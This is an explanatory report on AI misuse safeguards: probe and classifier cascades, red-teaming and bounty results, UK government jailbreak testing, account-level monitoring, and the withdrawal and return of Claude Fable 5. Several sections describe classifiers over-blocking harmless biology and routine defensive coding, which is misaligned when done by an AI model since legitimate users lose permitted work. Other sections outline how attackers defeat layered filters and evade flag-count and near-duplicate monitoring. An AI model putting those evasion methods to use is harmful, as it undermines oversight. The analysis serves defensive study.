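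The same post describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38 points from the 2025 paper as the baseline. But Anthropic's later version of the original design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Refusals had therefore already fallen before Anthropic added the probe, and the large improvement since 2025 is in how much compute the system uses.

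### Few attacks among many harmless requests

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmful requests are rare as well. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches all ten while blocking 0.05% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 500 harmless requests, so only 10 of the 510 people it stops, or about 2%, were asking for anything dangerous. In general, the harmful share of blocked requests is

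h × r / [ h × r + (1 − h) × f ],

where h is the harmful share of all requests, r is the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and f is the false-positive rate. In this example r is already 100%, so only a lower f can help. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, f would have to fall to 0.001%. A company that closed the account of everyone its filter blocked would nearly always be punishing the wrong person.

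The measured 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, including any real attacks. It is also an average over all users, and some are probably flagged more often than others. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the Haiku classifier did, so a chemist would probably have more queries flagged than someone planning a holiday.

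### When layers fail together

Developers often describe their safeguards as layers, each of which catches some of what the others miss. The chance that an attack gets past two layers is

P(past both) = P(past the first) × P(past the second, given that it got past the first).

If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the two fail independently, the second layer misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of all attacks succeed. If both layers miss the same attacks, the second stops none of the attacks that get past the first, so 10% succeed, the same as with one layer.

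Cunningham and colleagues checked for this on their saved attacks. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked so well. But this check measures only how often the layers fail together on the saved attacks. An attacker using optimisation searches for inputs that get past every layer, however rare such inputs are in that collection.

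Feedback about a single layer helps the attacker even more. Suppose each of two layers independently lets through one try in a thousand. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about a million tries on average. An attacker who can get past the first layer, keep what worked and then work on the second needs about 2,000, because the tries for each layer are added instead of multiplied. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that attackers could defeat a layered pipeline stage by stage.

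Sharma and colleagues tested the layers of their prototype on a sample of prompts from the red teaming. About 14% of attempts succeeded against Claude's ordinary safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. These are averages that include many weak attempts, since only about 16% worked even on a model with no safety training. The figures are good evidence that the classifiers blocked far more of these attempts than the training did, but they don't measure how long the whole system would withstand a determined search for a successful attack.

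In a cascade, unlike a set of layers that each check everything, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates. An attacker who fools the probe therefore gets past both stages. Anthropic guards against this by making the probe very sensitive, so that it escalates about a hundred times as much traffic as the system finally refuses.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" can show

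Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and no attack drew answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The best attack took 30 hours to find and counted as high-risk. This is a good result, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the second version is stronger than the first. In the public challenge of February 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people found them in the new system at the same rate, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be e^(−1736/3700), or about 63%.

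The counts of high-risk attacks are somewhat better evidence, but still weak. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the old pair of classifiers, a result at least as favourable to it as the observed 1 against the old pair's 13 would occur by chance about 15% of the time, given the number of attempts on each. The campaigns also differed, because Anthropic raised the top prize, replaced four of the eight questions along the way and put the classifiers in front of different Claude models.

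Who does the testing matters as much as how long it takes. In the bounty programme, no single jailbreak got the cascade of two language models to answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort, and the UK's AI Security Institute has built an automated attack on classifiers of this kind. A bounty of $25,000 to $35,000 attracts a limited amount of skill and patience, and a government or a criminal group might spend more.

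The result also depends on how success is defined. In the 2025 bounty, when an answer needed half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to count, nine reports contained such answers to more than six of the ten questions. When it needed the full detail, no report had more than five. Some of the best scores came from exploiting the grading by eliciting very long answers that touched on many of the expected points but were not much use.

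Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need reliable help with nearly all of them. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting one every time is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%. This also assumes that the steps are independent, but a technique that works on one step may well work on the next. An attacker who is stuck on a single step doesn't need a universal jailbreak. More than 30 of the reports included a half-detailed answer to the easiest question, and four included one to the hardest.

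### Probes at other companies

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to separate from legitimate work than questions about nerve agents. Long inputs were the hardest to handle. The simplest linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so one forbidden request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code hardly changes the average. That probe missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. The probe the team chose takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it missed 3%.

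Google's results on cost resemble Anthropic's. A cascade that sent only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

The two companies seem to agree less on how well probes resist attack. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than its internal state. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When a model rewrote harmful requests as stories, their chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Anthropic's red teaming tested the probe and classifier together, so it doesn't show whether a probe alone is hard to fool.

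OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 also had two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first checked whether a conversation touched on a dangerous topic such as biology, and the second looked more closely. By November 2026 OpenAI had published its own probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) lists it among related designs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, includes both blocking safeguards and monitoring in its plan for released models.

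Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a probe that monitors the company's Beam model for cyber misuse. It has only about 350,000 parameters but keeps a running memory of the conversation. The team labelled each request or action in the training data, so the probe learned to locate the harm within a long session. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a full language model given the same text.

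That comparison uses a threshold at which the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions. At a stricter threshold that flagged about 1% of them, it caught only 65% of the harmful passages. Many of the harmless test sessions were hard cases, and the looser threshold flagged only 0.56% of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions. That is still about ten times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system refuses, although the first figure counts whole sessions and the second counts single queries.

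The team also replayed attacks from an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 forbidden tasks, at least one successful attack still went undetected. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude write a short safety assessment of each conversation straight after responding. On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. Blocking at that rate would stop 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. Anthropic instead uses the assessments to rank conversations for human review, where a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the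 user. For blocking, Anthropic relies on real-time classifiers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new one for Fable 5 stopped a known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

In its 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic also planned for access controls, offline monitoring and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Access controls matter because a classifier screens only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, August 2026) described 11 months in which contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while the bioweapon classifiers were switched off.

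## UK government tests and monitoring across many requests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body established in 2023, works with leading AI companies to attack their safeguards so that the companies can fix the weaknesses it finds. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. One of its attacks, from February 2026, gives companies a strong reason to monitor the pattern of requests from each account as well as the individual requests.

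### How the institute tests

UK AISI's testers pose as attackers. A jailbreak counts as successful if it reliably extracts forbidden information across a range of requests and the answers are about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The testers report what they find, the company changes its safeguards, and the testers try again.

UK government testers work partly by hand and partly with programs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a chatbot refused a dangerous request, and the team's program then sent it thousands of prompts until it answered.

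The testers often know much more than an outsider could. For one set of tests, OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so the testers could attack one part of the system at a time. An equally skilled attacker without this help would probably need longer.

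### Hours of expert time

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, gave further figures that month in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*.

| What differs between the tests | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes, earlier system | over 7 hours, later system |
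| Type of harm, same model | about 10 minutes, other harms | about 5 hours, biological misuse |
| Company, recent models (biological misuse) | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The roughly forty-fold increase in the first row comes from only two systems, and the last row shows that some recent models were still easy to break. Safeguards against biological misuse are stronger mainly because companies have put more work into them, for example by adding classifiers that cover only that subject. Information that could help with biological misuse also has fewer harmless uses than information in some other categories, so a strict filter affects fewer legitimate users.

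More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public contest, UK AISI found that scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can converse in an encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

Davies calls time a rough measure. The 10-minute test was quick largely because a working attack was already public, while the seven-hour test required a new one. The testers also improve with practice, so a safeguard that takes them seven hours today is probably stronger than one that took seven hours a year ago. UK AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts.

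The institute's most recent published figures on how long jailbreaks take to develop are for cyberattacks. Its testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version.

GPT-5.6 followed in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike some of the disguises that got past Anthropic's first classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

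OpenAI had also run its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that fell to 0%. But OpenAI had used the same jailbreak to guide those changes, so the result is weak evidence about how well the safeguards would stop new attacks.

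GPT-5.6 Sol did better in an outside test by FAR.AI. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't necessarily conflict with UK AISI's result, because OpenAI had shown UK AISI the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts in real time.

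OpenAI has since made the model itself more resistant. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why UK AISI recommends monitoring

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated black-box attack costing a few hundred dollars had defeated leading deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but had needed hundreds of thousands of queries and set off many flags. UK AISI concludes that companies can't rely on judging one exchange at a time and should add batch-level monitoring. The research paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, explains that such an attack is hard to stop in any single exchange, but the search for it sets off many flags along the way.

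The attack ran on accounts that were exempt from bans. UK AISI says that on standard accounts the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. The result shows a weakness in the classifiers, but not whether the companies' full systems would have stopped the attack, or how soon.

Few people could have carried out this attack at the time. UK AISI took months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. AI agents that write attack programs may shorten the time needed. Both companies have added protections against this particular attack.

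### Counting flags

The simplest kind of monitoring counts how often an account's requests trigger a safety classifier. Suppose the classifier flags 0.05% of the requests from an ordinary account and 30% of those from an attack search. In 10,000 requests, the expected numbers are:

ordinary account: 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5 flags

attack search: 10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 flags.

If the company reviews any account that reaches 20 flags, it will review the attacker after about 67 requests. An ordinary account has about a one in three million chance of reaching 20 flags in 10,000 requests, if each request is flagged independently.

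A count is much better evidence than a single flag, which is usually a false positive. Suppose one account in a million is running a search, and an account draws F flags in n requests. The odds that it is a search become

odds before × (0.3 / 0.0005)^F × (0.7 / 0.9995)^(n − F).

Each flag multiplies the odds by 600, and each request without a flag multiplies them by about 0.7. Three flags in ten requests would raise the odds from one in a million to about 18 to 1 in favour of a search.

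However, real flags aren't independent, so this formula overstates the evidence. A toxicologist who spends an afternoon on one poison might easily get three flags in ten requests. If the classifier flagged 1% of the toxicologist's requests over a longer period, 10,000 requests would produce about 100 flags, five times the threshold.

The rates are so far apart that the company could be more lenient and raise the threshold to 200. The toxicologist would almost certainly stay below it, and the search would still reach it after about 670 of its hundreds of thousands of requests.

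The company also has to decide how long each flag counts. An attacker can get around flags that expire after a day by searching slowly. But if flags never expire, a busy account will eventually reach any fixed threshold through false positives alone, so the company needs to consider the rate of flags as well as the total.

### Near-duplicate requests and linked accounts

A search often changes one part of an attack at a time, so its requests tend to resemble each other. To measure the resemblance, a program can split each request into short overlapping runs of words and calculate

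|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of runs in two requests. If each request has 100 runs and they share 90, the similarity is 90/110, or about 82%. Comparing every pair of requests would take too long, so the program stores short fingerprints of the runs and looks for matches. An attacker can avoid word-for-word matches by rephrasing, and the company can respond by comparing vectors that represent meaning.

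Similar requests are often harmless. A company that sells a homework tutor may put the same page of instructions before every pupil's question, which produces millions of near-duplicates. Similarity is much more suspicious when the requests are also flagged.

Near-duplicates can also show that several accounts belong to one attacker. Other clues include shared payment details, devices and network addresses, although everyone at a university may share a network address.

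The opposite problem arises when one account serves many people. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models attach an identifier for each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else who uses the same app.

### Delay, review and suspension

A company can slow down a suspicious account before deciding whether to suspend it. If each reply took ten extra seconds, a search of 600,000 requests made one after another would take about 69 days longer. Someone asking a few dozen questions would wait a few extra minutes.

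Under OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6, an account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests or ask the user to apply for a trusted-access programme. In the most worrying cases it suspends or bans the account.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI has also given the monitoring systems more context about these users, so that they can detect misuse spread over several conversations.

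### Stateful detection for image classifiers

Researchers tried similar monitoring on image classifiers and called it stateful detection, because the defence keeps a record of earlier inputs. A black-box search for an adversarial example usually sends many slightly different versions of the same picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2019) proposed comparing each new picture with earlier ones and raising an alarm when too many were too similar. It also introduced attacks that disguise the similarity.

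In 2022, Huiying Li, Shawn Shan and colleagues published Blacklight, a defence that looks for matching fingerprints among the images submitted by all users, so opening new accounts does not help an attacker. In their tests, it detected all eight attacks, often after a handful of queries, and rejected the queries it detected.

The following year, Ryan Feng, Ashish Hooda and colleagues got past Blacklight and several similar defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their attacker used rejections to learn how the defence judged similarity, then chose queries the defence would accept. On several image datasets, attack success rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. This is an argument for reviewing accounts later, rather than rejecting queries immediately, and for not revealing which request raised the alarm.

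Near-duplicate detection is probably even weaker for language models, because two jailbreaks can have the same effect without sharing a sentence, whereas an adversarial image has to stay close to the original.

Flag counts may hold up better. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, also from 2023, Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini and Florian Tramèr designed attacks on image classifiers that cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but often needed many more queries in total. If an attacker on a language model achieved the larger reduction, the 3,000 flags in the example above would fall to about 410, still about twice the lenient threshold of 200.

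### What monitoring misses

An attacker can split the search across many accounts. A search of 600,000 requests with a 30% flag rate produces 180,000 flags. If the company suspends each account at 200 flags, the attacker needs about 900 accounts, which may not be much of an obstacle if accounts are free and the company can't link them.

The attacker could also hide the flags among harmless requests. To bring the overall rate down to an ordinary 0.05%, they would have to spread the 180,000 flags over 360 million requests. At an assumed $0.0005 per request, monitoring would then have raised the cost of the attack 600-fold, from $300 to $180,000. A criminal group or a government might still pay that.

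Monitoring is much less useful against an attack developed on another model, like the jailbreaks CyberScoop described, because the company running the target system can't observe the search. The attacker may send only a few requests, and if the jailbreak works well, none of them triggers a flag. However, many attacks don't transfer between models, and outsiders have no copy of a company's private classifier to practise on, so monitoring may push attackers towards a less reliable method. If many people later use the same jailbreak, near-duplicate detection may find it.

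Nobody monitors an open-weight model that a user runs privately, and the user can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any classifier that came with it. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even perfect monitoring of closed models might therefore keep a dangerous hacking ability from attackers for only a few months. UK AISI argues that this delay is still valuable because defenders can use it to prepare.

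### Privacy and mistaken suspensions

A company can't recognise a pattern across a month of requests if it deletes everything after a day. It can limit what it keeps, because it can count flags without storing the conversations and detect near-duplicates from fingerprints of the text. But a human reviewer needs to read some of the text to tell a toxicologist from someone planning a poisoning, and linking accounts means collecting information about the people behind them. Anthropic had to weigh similar considerations in its retention and reporting rules for Claude Fable 5.

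Some innocent people will also reach the threshold. Suppose a service has a million ordinary accounts and ten attackers. If the threshold flags all ten attackers and one in 10,000 ordinary accounts, the company will have 110 accounts to deal with, 100 of them innocent. Automatic suspension would be a mistake at those rates, but a person could review 110 accounts.

The innocent accounts would mostly belong to people whose work resembles an attack, such as security researchers testing their own systems. OpenAI admits that account-level enforcement is a "coarse tool" and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It also warned that the checks on GPT-6 Astra might interrupt legitimate tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

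OpenAI's trusted-access programmes give verified researchers looser limits, though the company still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Individual security researchers must prove their identity to join, and those who can't or won't do so keep the ordinary limits.

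## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to restrict the model. Researchers at Amazon had just reported a way to bypass its safety classifiers. Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique but also flagged more harmless requests.

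### Release behind a wide safety margin

Anthropic released the model on 9 June in two forms with the same weights. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that detect requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

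Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to SC Media, Anthropic's automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back whenever a classifier blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8, although most of the tasks were simple. In a public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks and no universal jailbreak.

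Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin". They deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless but lie close to harmful ones, and the margin for Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier model. A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

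p × H > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (c + H).

If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that threshold are harmless. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes blocking a harmless request less bad, because the user still gets an answer, and so justifies an even lower threshold.

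The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a minor jailbreak, because a request that only just gets past the classifier was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor in this sense.

In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
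| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | block |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | allow |

A search for flaws therefore counts as high or low risk depending on what other models can do, which a classifier can't learn from the request.

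Anthropic said at launch that at least 95% of sessions ran without any switch to Opus (Fortune, 2026), and conceded that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions set off the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months.

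Soon after the launch, a jailbreaker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful answers from Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had got the model past its own refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as real only if it gives meaningful help with something dangerous, while many jailbreakers count any answer that the model was supposed to refuse.

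### The Amazon report and the export order

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials in a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

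Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The requirement covered access by any foreign national, even inside the United States, so it applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

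Katie Moussouris, a security expert, describes the Amazon report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown her the report. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, and argues that no developer could block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

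Anthropic's tests also suggest that the results were unremarkable, because Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argues in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could hardly release any new ones.

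The government's concern went beyond this one technique. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and a person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the finding when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Officials already distrusted the company. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

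In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic, CyberScoop reported.

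The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives a better argument for intervention. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. If those safeguards were easy to bypass, Fable 5 might pose a risk that would justify government action if it came from any other technology.

The published evidence doesn't establish whether Fable 5's safeguards were easy to get round. The Amazon researchers used known and planted flaws, so their test could show that the model would look for flaws when they reworded the request, but not whether the same wording would have led it to a flaw that only Mythos can find. Anthropic was trying to keep the ability to find such flaws from the public.

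### A new classifier for one technique

On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report.

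Anthropic says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Even with a failure rate just under 1%, an attacker who keeps trying will probably get some answers, so the protection depends a good deal on Anthropic's further claim that these answers aren't detailed enough to help them.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its post.

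The drawback was more false positives during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but gave no rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She adds that the export controls did not slow attackers who have open-weight or foreign models. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 to find research on jailbreaks for an article, the system switched to Opus 4.8.

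Anthropic has since reduced some of these drawbacks. In August it rewrote its biology classifier's rules to describe in detail more harmless uses that should be allowed, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier sent biology questions to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, about 85% less often. Most questions about symptoms or lab results should now reach Fable 5, while those on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

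Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. However, every user can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. In June, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block this behaviour, and about two months later it decided to allow it in a stronger model. That supports Moussouris's view that the behaviour was mainly useful for defence, although other models had also improved in the meantime.

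### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for jailbreaks that pose no real danger, through low, medium and high, to critical at CJS-4. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

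| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | widely available tools can do the same | it greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | it works on a single vulnerability | it works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | it takes skilled prompting and many retries | it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | finding it takes months of specialist work | it is already public |

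Write G, B, W and D for the four scores, in the order of the table. The initial level is

CJS-0 if G = 0, and otherwise the level whose range contains G + B + W + D.

Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a public prompt that removes a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The assessor may raise the initial level, for example if the jailbreak has already uncovered a serious new flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

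Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scores behave roughly like logarithms, and adding two of them corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should have zero severity however easy it is to use. Addition alone wouldn't produce that result, so the scale needs a separate rule for G = 0.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging tool that many Java programs use. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, G would have been high, and the assessor would have added the other three scores to get a serious rating. If a jailbreak got a present-day model to do the same thing, G would be 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even if it were public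 and worked first time.

By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would probably also be CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests correctly showed that weaker models could do everything in the report. But a developer has an incentive to find a low capability gain when it tests its own model. The score in the draft also depends on what a successful jailbreak gives the attacker, and in June nobody outside had shown what else this one might have unlocked. A shared scale would have made the disagreement clearer but would not have resolved it.

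Software flaws already have a standard score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The US standards institute NIST gave Log4Shell a 10 (Beraud, 2024). A CVSS score describes the flaw itself, so Log4Shell's hasn't fallen now that every scanner can find it, whereas a jailbreak's CJS level falls as other tools catch up.

CVSS also rests on much more work than the CJS draft, which adds up four judgements. According to a user guide reposted by CISO2CISO (2023), the designers of CVSS version 4.0 sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups. They asked experts to compare the groups, ranked them by severity and decided where each band should begin.

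Even so, many security teams found CVSS a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed, and that the US government has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. Similarly, the four axes of the CJS scale don't include what the model has access to, although a jailbreak matters far more in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

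Resilient Cyber also argues that AI companies shouldn't own the scale used to judge their models. It suggests handing the work to an outside body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation with its own draft scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that OWASP project.

### Repairing faster than attackers search

Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks in its models, so it relies partly on fixing them quickly. When Fable 5 returned, the company opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report security flaws. It also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and said it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attacks, although this policy loses it some goodwill.

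The value of quick repair depends on how fast attackers search. Suppose that an attacker needs S days to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and that the company needs R days to discover and block it. The attacker has a working jailbreak for this fraction of the time:

R / (S + R).

The repair after Amazon's report took about 19 days. If every repair took that long and an attacker needed 30 days to find each new jailbreak, the attacker would have a working one 39% of the time. One-day repairs would reduce that to 3%, but if automated search also cut the attacker's time to one day, the figure would rise to 50%. A company can also withdraw the model during the repair, as Anthropic had to, but this stops all legitimate use.

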